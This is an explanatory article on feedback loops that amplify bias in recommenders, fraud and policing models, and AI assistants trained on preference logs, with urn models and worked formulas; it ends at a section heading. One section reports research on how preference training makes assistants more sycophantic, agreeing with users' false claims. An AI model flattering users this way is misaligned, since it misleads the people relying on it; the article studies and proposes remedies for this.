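# Feedback loops that amplify bias in deployed systems: recommenders, assistant preference logs and fraud models

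## How a system's outputs become its next training data

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs shape the data on which its developers next train it. Such loops are common because many deployed models rank, approve or select, and those decisions determine which outcomes anyone can record. For example, a video service collects clicks only on the videos it displayed, and a bank finds out who repays only among the people it lent to. When developers train the next version on those records, the old version's selection patterns carry over to the new one.

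Bias here means a systematic tilt for or against some items, answers or groups that their true merit or risk does not justify. In each retraining round, a team deploys a model, collects data and trains again. Over these rounds, a small bias present at launch may fade, persist or grow. Which of these happens depends a good deal on how the developers treat cases they have no record of.

### One retraining round in three systems

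A recommender scores the items in a catalogue for a given user, ranks them and shows the top few. The platform logs what the user clicks or watches, developers retrain the model on the log, and the new model ranks the catalogue again. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of over 180 papers, describes this cycle as running from users to data, from data to model, and from model back to users. The cycle can repeat quickly. *TubiFM* (2026) describes a video-streaming service's ranking model, which is retrained daily. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a ranker that trains continuously on users' actions and passes an updated copy to the live service every 10 minutes.

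The log contains no reactions to items that the recommender never showed. A film without clicks may be bad, or nobody may have come across it. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), on academic ebook collections, argues that an apparent lack of preference is often a lack of exposure, meaning that users were rarely or never shown the item. Clicks on displayed items are also hard to interpret, because an item's position and audience depended on the recommender's earlier estimate of its appeal. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) warns that a model fitted to such logs may learn what the recommender selected.

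An AI assistant writes its answers rather than selecting them from a catalogue. Some users rate an answer or choose between two, and the company stores these reactions in a preference log. Developers use the log to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, deploy it, and collect ratings on the new answers.

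Most of the ratings missing from an assistant's preference log are for answers the assistant could have written but didn't. Many answers it did write also go unrated, and the users who rate answers may differ from those who don't. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate from the logged ratings to unrated answers and to users who don't rate. If it overrates flattery, for example, the next assistant writes more flattering answers, and the next batch of ratings includes fewer plain answers to compare them with.

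Some recommenders now use the same two-model arrangement. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In this system, a generator proposes candidates and a reward model estimates their value. Both models update from the same stream of logged feedback. The generator's past choices help determine what the reward model can learn from, so the reward model is not an outside check on the generator.

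A fraud model scores incoming cases to help investigators choose which to check. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims in a year and its investigators have time to check only the 1,000 with the highest scores. They record which of those were fraudulent, and developers train next year's model on the findings. The other 99,000 claims have no verified outcome. If the database records them as honest, which is an easy default, every undetected fraud among them is mislabeled, and the next model learns to give similar claims low scores.

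### Selective labels

Selective labels are outcomes known only for the cases that a system selected to show, approve or investigate. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which focuses on human decision-makers and uses bail as its main example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, and judges do not release defendants at random. A model that predicts well for released defendants may therefore predict badly for those who were detained.

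The problem occurs wherever an organization screens cases. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes child-welfare agencies, which observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports they decided to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, policing, credit and financial auditing, which is closely related to fraud detection.

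D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to test a model against its loan officers' past decisions. When the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But there was no repayment record to check for loans the officers had refused and the model would have approved. The company could therefore use its records to test a stricter lending policy, but not a more generous one.

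Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour explains, put a figure on the uncertainty that remains. With one set of loan officers for comparison and no further information about applicants, the distance between the best and the worst case for the model is

$$(1+\ell)\,\Pr(\text{officers refuse and model approves}),$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of lending to a defaulter. A larger pile of the same kind of records does not shrink this distance. Outcomes for applicants whom those officers would have refused do.

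Selective labels can occur without a feedback loop. For example, a judge may apply the same habits for years, regardless of what any model learns from them. A feedback loop forms when a model trained on the selected cases makes the next selection.

### A bias that starts, persists or grows

Suppose a service has two films that its users would enjoy equally, and its first model gives film A 55% of the exposure. The extra five percentage points are a starting bias, which may have come from an advertising campaign, sparse launch data or chance. Bias amplification refers only to growth in this bias, such as A's share rising to 60% after one retraining round and 67% after two. If A still has 55% after ten rounds, the bias has persisted but has not been amplified.

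A large bias, a rising count of victims and a change in users' tastes can each be mistaken for amplification. A large bias in a deployed model may have come entirely from the original training data. The count of victims can rise even when the bias stays constant. For example, an insurer that wrongly accuses 200 honest young drivers every year has made 2,000 false accusations after ten years. And if users come to prefer film A for reasons of their own, its growing exposure is not bias. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call changes from outside the model exogenous and changes caused by its deployment endogenous. A chart of exposure over time does not separate the two.

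Selective labels explain why bias persists, since nothing in the log contradicts a mistakenly low score for a film that nobody sees. For bias to grow, a biased model must also produce data that is more biased than the model itself. Chen and colleagues write as though this normally happens, with the loop intensifying biases until the rich get richer. But Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias, and their simulations support this.

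### Five types of loop

Pagan and colleagues sorted the loops in 24 earlier papers by asking which part of the process a decision goes on to affect.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | A voice assistant works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so new recordings come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion |
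| Feature | The measurements that the model takes as input | A borrower repays a loan and has a higher credit score at the next application |
| Model | The data for training or testing | A hiring model receives information about skills only for the candidates whom the company hired |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high predicted risk of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |

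The model loop, which amounts to selective labels plus retraining, matters most here because recommenders, assistants and fraud models all have it. Sampling loops probably come next, because dissatisfied users leave a recommender or an assistant and stop supplying clicks and ratings. Individual loops matter where people use a system often enough for it to alter their tastes or opinions. Fraud detection is also prone to what Pagan and colleagues call adversarial loops, in which people respond strategically to past decisions, for instance by changing whatever they believe triggers a check. Several loops can run at once, which makes it hard to attribute a growing bias to any one of them.

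Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single video, which the recommender showed to anyone whose predicted interest exceeded one half. With the model loop running, the platform learned only from users who had received the recommendation. Its predictions soon became accurate for the first group but stayed poor for much longer for the second. They eventually improved only because measurement noise occasionally pushed a member of the second group over the threshold, which let the platform learn from that user.

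The simulated recommender began by underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the feature loop corrected this error by supplying fresh observations of users' behaviour. The sampling loop shrank the second group from 504 users to 89, because users who received no recommendation left and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The groups had started out almost equal in size, so this loop created an imbalance instead of amplifying one. The simulated platform had only one video, so the numbers don't apply elsewhere, but the general finding does: knowing that a system has a feedback loop isn't enough to predict which way its bias will move.

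### Loops that change the data and loops that change people

The model loop changes only the recorded data. When a model sends more young drivers for checking, they do not become more fraudulent, and an investigator could still find their true fraud rate by checking claims at random. Sampling loops change who is present, but do not necessarily change anyone's character or tastes.

Individual and outcome loops change the people and outcomes that the data describe. If a news recommender has changed a reader's opinion, an accurate survey of that reader will now match the recommender's predictions. Pagan and colleagues connect individual loops with historical bias, in which the data describe the world accurately but earlier unfair decisions helped shape that world. Better measurement alone cannot undo this bias, because doing so requires knowing what the person would have been like without the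 system, which no log records.

These effects do not always confirm the model's predictions. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two hospital models. A forecast that a patient will probably die can be self-fulfilling, because it can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can be self-negating, because it can lead to follow-up care that prevents the return. A team that retrained on either set of outcomes without recording what the doctors did would misjudge patients' risk.

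### From maintenance problem to performative prediction

Engineers wrote about feedback loops as a maintenance problem before theorists gave them a general framework. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience at Google and used the idea of technical debt, the extra work that building software in a hurry creates later. They called a loop direct when a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and hidden when two systems affect each other through the world. For example, if one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, improving either changes how users click on both. By their definition, the three loops described above are direct.

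Sculley and colleagues warned that a team cannot easily predict how a model will behave before releasing it if the model's behaviour will alter its own data. The problem is harder to spot when it builds up gradually, as it may when updates are rare. Bandit algorithms, which deliberately try uncertain options to learn about them, were in theory the right tool for direct loops, but Sculley and colleagues doubted that they would scale to the number of options in real products. They suggested adding some randomisation or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) treated exploration as an engineering task, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) still lists hidden feedback loops among the failure patterns relevant to systems built on language models.

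Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from the more general observation that a deployed prediction can change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause economic activity that spoiled the forecast. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can come true even if publishing it affects the outcome. Let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast $\hat y$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, there must be at least one forecast for which $R(\hat y) = \hat y$, so the outcome matches the forecast.

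For machine learning, write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. Retraining then means choosing

$$\theta_{k+1} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_k)),$$

that is, the model with the smallest average error on the data that its predecessor brought about. A model is performatively stable if this step leaves it where it is. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model when the data respond mildly enough. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the data shift when the model changes, $\beta$ how strongly the slope of the error function reacts to a shift in the data, and $\gamma$ how sharply the error function curves around its minimum. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that number. At one half,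 three rounds leave no more than an eighth of the distance.

Convergence does not guarantee a good model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model brings about give no reason to replace it, even when another model would do better once deployed. In the terms used above, a biased stable model is a case of persistence, because the bias has stopped growing but retraining will not remove it. Accuracy does not guarantee a good model either, since a platform can reduce its errors by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, rather than by learning what they like. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

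The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. This assumption doesn't fit a recommender whose log accumulates well. A model launched on a new platform would start with different users and viewing histories than the same model launched after a biased predecessor had run for a year.

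## Mathematical models of the loop

When a log accumulates, each new system learns from what all its predecessors selected, so a mathematical model of the loop has to include that history. An urn of coloured balls is about the simplest model that does this. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so the early draws affect all the later ones. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn to study software that directs police patrols, and their model can describe fraud checks with little change. Assistants require a different model because preference training shifts the probability of every possible answer at once.

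### An urn for fraud checks

Suppose an insurer receives equal numbers of claims from two areas, A and B, and has one investigator, who checks one claim a day. The investigator picks the area at random, with probability proportional to the number of frauds already recorded there. If the log has 30 frauds from A and 20 from B, the chance of checking a claim from A is 60%. A check uncovers fraud with probability $\lambda_A$ in area A and $\lambda_B$ in area B. An area's count goes up by one only when a check there uncovers fraud.

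Each ball represents a record, and its colour represents the record's area. In the original version, the areas are neighbourhoods, the checks are police patrols, and the records are of crimes that officers discover while patrolling.

Ensign and colleagues set the target that each area's share of the police should match its share of the crime. By that standard, if the true fraud rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, A should receive 10/21, or 47.6%, of the checks. They also assumed, generously, that a visit uncovers crime at exactly the true rate. No record in the log is false and no investigator is prejudiced, so any error in the outcome comes from the choice of where to look.

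### Equal rates: the starting counts decide

Take the case where both areas have the same fraud rate $\lambda$, and let $s$ be A's share of the records. Checks that find nothing leave the log unchanged, so only the days that add a record matter. As Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, puts it, the model's clock counts records rather than patrols. On such a day, the probability that the new record comes from A is

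$$\frac{s\lambda}{s\lambda+(1-s)\lambda}=s.$$

The fraud rate cancels, so the new record carries no information about which area has more fraud. If the log holds $n$ records, A's expected share after the next one is $(ns+s)/(n+1) = s$, so on average the bias persists without growing. An insurer whose log starts with 60% of its records from A can expect to send 60% of its checks there indefinitely, although the correct share is 50%.

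Any one insurer gets a single history rather than the average of many, and in a single history the share does move. A few lucky finds in A lead to more checks in A, which lead to more finds. The movements shrink as the log grows, because one more record matters less and less, and the share settles down. The value at which it settles is a random draw from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

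$$x^{\,n_A-1}(1-x)^{\,n_B-1},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the counts at the start. With one record from each area, every long-run share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With ten from each, the standard deviation of the long-run share is about 11 percentage points, and with a hundred from each it is about 3.5. The fraud rate does not appear in the formula. Two insurers with identical customers could end up with very different, and equally stable, ideas of where their fraud is, and the danger is greatest for the one that launched with the least data.

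An investigator who tossed a fair coin each morning would learn within a reasonable time that the two rates are equal.

### Rates of 10% and 11%: all checks go to one area

When the rates differ, they no longer cancel. The probability that the next record comes from B is

$$\frac{(1-s)\lambda_B}{s\lambda_A+(1-s)\lambda_B}.$$

If the odds of B to A in the existing log are $o$, the odds for the next record are $o\times\lambda_B/\lambda_A$, or $1.1\,o$ when the rates are 10% and 11%. Starting from an even split, new records come from B 52.4% of the time, which is the correct share. But once B has 52.4% of the log, 54.8% of new records come from B, and once B has 54.8%, this rises to 57.1%. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of the existing log, so the log can only settle when one area has all the records. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100% with probability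 1, whatever the starting counts, as long as neither is zero.

This is bias amplification in the strict sense, and the model counts the same evidence twice. Because A has a lower fraud rate, each check there already yields fewer records. Having fewer records then leads to fewer checks in A, which reduces the number of records again.

The theorem gives the limit but not the speed of convergence, which is extremely slow when the rates are this close. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) derives growth rates for urns of this type. By those rates, if B's records grow in proportion to the total number $n$, A's grow in proportion to $n^{10/11}$, so A's share shrinks only as $n^{-1/11}$. If an insurer began with 500 frauds on record in each area, then, leaving chance aside, B's count would have to reach about 43,000 before A's share fell to 40%, and over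 a million before it fell to a third. Franchini points out that A's count also never stops growing, even while its share goes to zero.

An insurer that discards old records gets there much sooner. If developers train each year's model only on the previous year's findings, the odds in favour of B multiply by 1.1 every year. From an even start, and again leaving chance aside, B would receive 72% of the checks after ten years and 92% after 25. Old records slow the drift here, although dropping stale data is normally good practice.

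Whether the end point is a failure depends on what the insurer wants. Franchini notes that the same urn describes a learner who chooses between two options in proportion to the rewards each has given so far, and such a learner ought to end up with the better option. An insurer that cares only about frauds found per check has no reason to regret checking only B. But honest claimants in B do have a complaint, because their group gets all the checks over a one-point difference in risk. The insurer would also be slow to find out if fraud in A doubled.

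### Allocation rules other than strict proportion

In the urn model, the investigator checks each area with probability proportional to its count in the log, and the results depend heavily on this. More generally, the probability can be proportional to the count raised to some power $q$. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, show that the proportional case, $q=1$, is the borderline between two regimes. If $q$ is above 1, one area eventually receives every new record, even when the true rates are equal, and which area this is depends on chance. If $q$ is below 1 and the true rates are equal, the shares even out whatever the starting counts.

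Above the borderline, the leader emerges early. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* considers two bins that together hold a very large number of balls, with 52% of them in one bin. It reports that this bin's share will, with very high probability, never fall to 51%.

An office that checks only the highest-scoring claims is probably closer to a large $q$ than to $q=1$, since a small difference in score can determine whether a group receives any checks. The urn of Ensign and colleagues amplifies differences less. Under a gentler rule, in which the investigator follows the square root of each area's count, Franchini's formula for this family of urns implies that the checks settle at the correct split, 47.6% for A and 52.4% for B.

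The same formula covers a simplified recommender with one user and two items, where the chance of a click on an item depends on its past clicks raised to a power. If the user likes both items equally and the power is above 1, eventually all new clicks go to one item. Franchini adds that a recommender that also learns from similar users no longer reduces to a single urn, so this result applies to only one mechanism.

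### Adding independent reports

So far the log contains only what the investigator found. Insurers also receive tip-offs, and police receive emergency calls, which arrive whether or not anyone was looking. Ensign and colleagues give these reports a weight $w$ and discovered cases a weight $1-w$, and assume that reports also follow the true rates. The expected weight that a day adds to the log is then

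$$\lambda_A\big[(1-w)s+w\big]\ \text{for A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_B\big[(1-w)(1-s)+w\big]\ \text{for B}.$$

Only the first term in each bracket depends on where the investigator goes. The long-run share is the value of $s$ at which A's part of the new weight equals its part of the old. This condition is a quadratic equation, and if A is the area with the lower rate, its relevant solution is

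$$s^*=\frac{1+\kappa}{2}-\sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2-\frac{\kappa\,\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{w(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}{(1-w)(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}.$$

$\kappa$ measures the weight of the independent reports relative to the weighted difference in discovered fraud. The values in the table below are calculated from this formula with rates of 10% and 11%, not taken from real claims.

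| Weight on independent reports | A's long-run share of checks (true rate 10%) | B's long-run share of checks (true rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) | 52.4% (correct) |

Giving independent reports 1% of the weight is enough to keep A's share from falling to zero, and giving them half the weight brings it within about a point of the correct share. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the error without removing it, and the table also shows this. The remaining error is larger when the areas differ more, which, as they observe, is when a predictive system is supposed to be useful. With rates of 10% and 20%, A's correct share is 33.3%, but the formula gives 26.8% when reports have half the weight and only 8.9% when they have a tenth.

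The bottom row is correct only because the model assumes that people everywhere are equally likely to report fraud or crime. If people in B were half as likely to report fraud as people in A, a system that relied entirely on reports would send 64.5% of its checks to A, the safer area.

Real crime reporting rates differ between communities. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes research in Kensington, London, where middle-class residents were more likely to report crimes and the police were more likely to record their complaints. The police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. According to work reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), reporting also depends on whether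 residents see the police as legitimate, and the resulting errors vary between places and over time.

The weight of independent reports in practice depends on the offence. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*, about 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. On those figures, the lower rows of the table apply to crime in general. Insurance fraud is probably nearer the top, because the victim is the insurer, which usually doesn't know it has been cheated until someone checks.

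### Dropping records from over-visited areas

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that requires no outside data. Whenever the investigator finds a fraud, draw a second ball from the urn, and add the new record only if the second ball has the other colour. The probability of adding a record from A is then

$$s\times\lambda_A\times(1-s),$$

for choosing A, finding fraud and drawing a B ball. For B it is $(1-s)\times\lambda_B\times s$. Both contain the factor $s(1-s)$, so it cancels when we compare them, and the new records arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A:\lambda_B$ whatever the log looks like. The share then moves to 47.6%.

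If 90% of checks go to A, the insurer should discard 90% of the frauds found there and 10% of those found in B. With equal fraud rates, this rule discards half of all findings when the checks are evenly split and 82% when they are split 90 to 10. An insurer could instead keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to its selection probability, the chance that the system would choose that case. Neither method helps with an area that the system never checks, because there are no records from it.

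When the log includes reports as well as discovered cases, Ensign and colleagues filter only the latter. They also give more weight to reports from whichever area the officer did not visit, to make an area's expected contribution the same whether or not the officer visits it.

They tested the urn with and without the correction on data for Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled for an earlier study of drug policing. One comparison used the two regions with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. They took the true rates to be 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, based on estimates from a synthetic population and public health data rather than arrests. The correct share of patrols for the first region was therefore 56.7%. They ran each 1,000-day simulation 1,000 times, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate software that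 trains on recent data.

With discovered incidents only, the uncorrected urn eventually sent 100% of patrols to the first region, while the corrected urn settled at around 56.7%. When reported and discovered incidents had equal weight, the uncorrected urn came closer to the correct share but still missed it. By the formula above, it settles at about 60%.

A second comparison tested the correction on starting data that were much further from the truth. It paired the same top region with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents, so 99% of the initial records came from the top region. The estimated true rate in the other region was 2.36 incidents a day, which made the correct share for the top region 61.0%. In the corrected urn, the top region's share fell from 99% to around that figure. Ensign and colleagues obtained broadly similar results when they filtered the input to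 an implementation of actual policing software.

The experiment tests the mathematics with realistic numbers, but the simulated officers still discovered crime at the assumed true rates. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and say that without it the runaway problem would remain but their solutions might stop working. The model also represents a case only by its area. A real fraud model scores claims on many features, so finding fraud in one area can change its scores in another. The model also keeps the true rates fixed, so it can't represent deterrence or fraudsters who move to unchecked areas.

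### When preference training makes a behaviour more common

An assistant's developers also train on selected data, but here the quantity that drifts is how likely the assistant is to give a certain kind of answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training makes an unwanted behaviour more frequent. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training an assistant against a reward model. In their tests, sycophancy means agreeing with a false claim in the user's prompt.

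Fix one prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the score that the reward model assigns to it. Training tries to raise the average score, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Write $\alpha$ for the strength of training, so that a larger $\alpha$ means a weaker penalty. The ideal solution to this trade-off is

$$\pi_\alpha(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\alpha r(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\alpha r}\big],$$

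where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the starting model's answers. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\alpha r}$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities again sum to one. At $\alpha=1$, an answer that scores one point above another becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to it.

Now let $g(y)$ equal 1 if an answer shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The behaviour's frequency is the average of $g$, which after training is $\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\alpha r}]/Z$. Subtracting the frequency before training gives

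$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha[g]-\mathbb{E}_0[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\alpha r}]-\mathbb{E}_0[g]\,\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\alpha r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,\,e^{\alpha r}\big)}{Z}.$$

Since $Z$ is positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponential of the reward across the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing answers tend to score well, even if nobody intended to reward it.

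For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the result takes a simpler form. Let $p$ be its starting frequency, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\alpha r}$ over answers with and without it. Then the new frequency $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{m_1}{m_0}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $m_1/m_0$, much as the urn multiplied the odds of area B by 1.1. The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting frequency. If $m_1/m_0$ is 1.65, training raises a 30% rate of agreement with a false claim to 41%, but a 1% rate to only 1.6%. A model that assigns high probability to the correct answer regardless of what the user believes rarely agrees with false claims, so training has little agreement to amplify.

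When training is weak, the frequency of agreeing answers changes by approximately $\alpha\,p(1-p)$ times the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. The sign of the gap therefore determines the direction of the change. Strong training can move the frequency in the opposite direction, because $e^{\alpha r}$ gives a few very high scores much more weight. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak training favours agreement. At $\alpha=1$, the corrections that score 5 receive enough weight that training favours correction.

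### Where the reward gap comes from

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' scores. The reward model can learn whether agreement is better or worse than correction only from mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. Shapira and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a reward model that fits the raters' choices, the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting answers in these pairs equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If raters chose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap would be about 0.5. At $\alpha=1$ and with no other variation in scores, this would multiply the odds of agreement by about 1.6.

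The gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most mixed pairs, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided contests. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters still prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, and therefore so is the gap.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Given the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but it would apply to an assistant's preference log, where the user who rates an answer is normally the one who wrote the prompt.

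### How often real reward models favour agreement

To find out how common a positive gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and used versions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can but aren't sure. In another type of prompt, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models, which had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

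The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar across the reward models and slightly higher for prompts that challenged a first answer. On most prompts, the correcting answers scored higher on average, so the theory predicts that training would reduce sycophancy there.

A second experiment tested that prediction with best-of-$N$ selection, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no retraining, so it isolates the reward model's effect. A similar covariance formula applies, in which an answer's weight depends on its rank. With $N=16$, an answer at the 90th percentile of the scores becomes about 3.3 times as likely, while a median answer almost never appears. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap, measured on answers from a different model. As $N$ increased,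 sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after preference training than before it.

The test of direction is good evidence for the mechanism, but the 30 to 40% figure is rougher. The two sets of answers were generated with different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. Companies also often use much larger reward models, trained on private data. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and no developer has either.

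### Repeating the round

The theorem covers one round of training. If each new round starts from the model the last one produced, and the reward gap stays the same, the odds of agreement multiply by 1.65 every round. A model that begins by agreeing with 30% of false claims would then agree with 41%, 54%, 66% and 76% of them after successive rounds. The same arithmetic describes the insurer that trained only on last year's findings, except that its factor is 1.1.

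In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model an image generator that is repeatedly trained on the pictures of its own that users pick, as when a service offers four versions and the user keeps one. If users choose among very many pictures according to a fixed reward, $t$ rounds of this have the same effect as one round of preference training at $t$ times the strength. After enough rounds, all probability is concentrated on the outputs with the highest reward, and variety disappears. The number of options limits the speed, since a choice among four pictures can at most quadruple the probability of any picture in a round.

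Ferbach and colleagues also consider the case where part of every training set comes from a fixed source, such as real data or the original model. The average reward still ends up higher than at the start, but the model stays within a bounded distance of the source. The table applies their mixing formula to the sycophancy example and compares the result with that of a developer who goes back to the original model for every round. All figures are calculated assuming a multiplier of 1.65.

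| Round | Each round starts from the previous model | The same, but half the training data come from the original model | Each round restarts from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 36% | 41% |
| 2 | 54% | 39% | 41% |
| 3 | 66% | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 42% | 41% |
| Long run | 100% | 42% | 41% |

When a reward model favours agreement and stays unchanged, the bias keeps compounding only if each round builds on the last without an anchor.

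In practice the reward does change, because developers retrain the reward model too. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats the interaction between the assistant and the reward model as a game. The gap may widen or narrow from round to round. It could widen because there are fewer plain answers to compare. If the assistant agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, 42% of random pairs of its answers contain one agreement and one correction. At 95% agreement, fewer than 10% do, and these are the only pairs that could correct the reward model's mistake. But raters who grow tired of flattery could supply new comparisons that narrow the gap, and none of these formulas predicts which effect is stronger.

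### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to block the growth by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that does so is

$$c=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and a multiplier of 1.65, $c$ is 0.50, and the model that agreed 30% of the time before training still agrees 30% of the time afterwards. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this is the closest to what ordinary preference training would have produced. The penalty should therefore interfere as little as possible with whatever else the training was meant to teach. Where the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero.

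Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds average agreement steady across a set of prompts. Either version needs a detector that can recognise agreement with a false claim, even an implied one, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the assistant to exploit its errors.

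The penalty also preserves the starting model's sycophancy. In a loop, the previous round usually produced the starting model, so if a developer omitted the penalty for one round, restoring it would hold agreement at 41% instead of 30%.

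## Simulations of recommenders and inspection systems

Each formula so far follows one quantity, such as an area's share of the checks or the frequency of agreement with false claims. A recommender with thousands of users and films has too many interacting parts for that, so researchers simulate the loop. They also use simulations because outsiders have little access to platforms' data and studies of real users tend to be short, as Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) note in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*.

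To build a simulation, researchers first set the true values, such as how much each user would enjoy each film or how much crime each area has. They then choose a model, which has access only to the log, and a response rule, which determines when a recommendation leads to a click or a patrol leads to a recorded crime. They repeat the retraining round, often dozens of times, using the rule in place of real people. Because the researchers set the true values, they can measure the model's bias exactly. But they also set the response rule, and some published results follow almost directly from it.

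### Popularity and minority tastes in a film recommender

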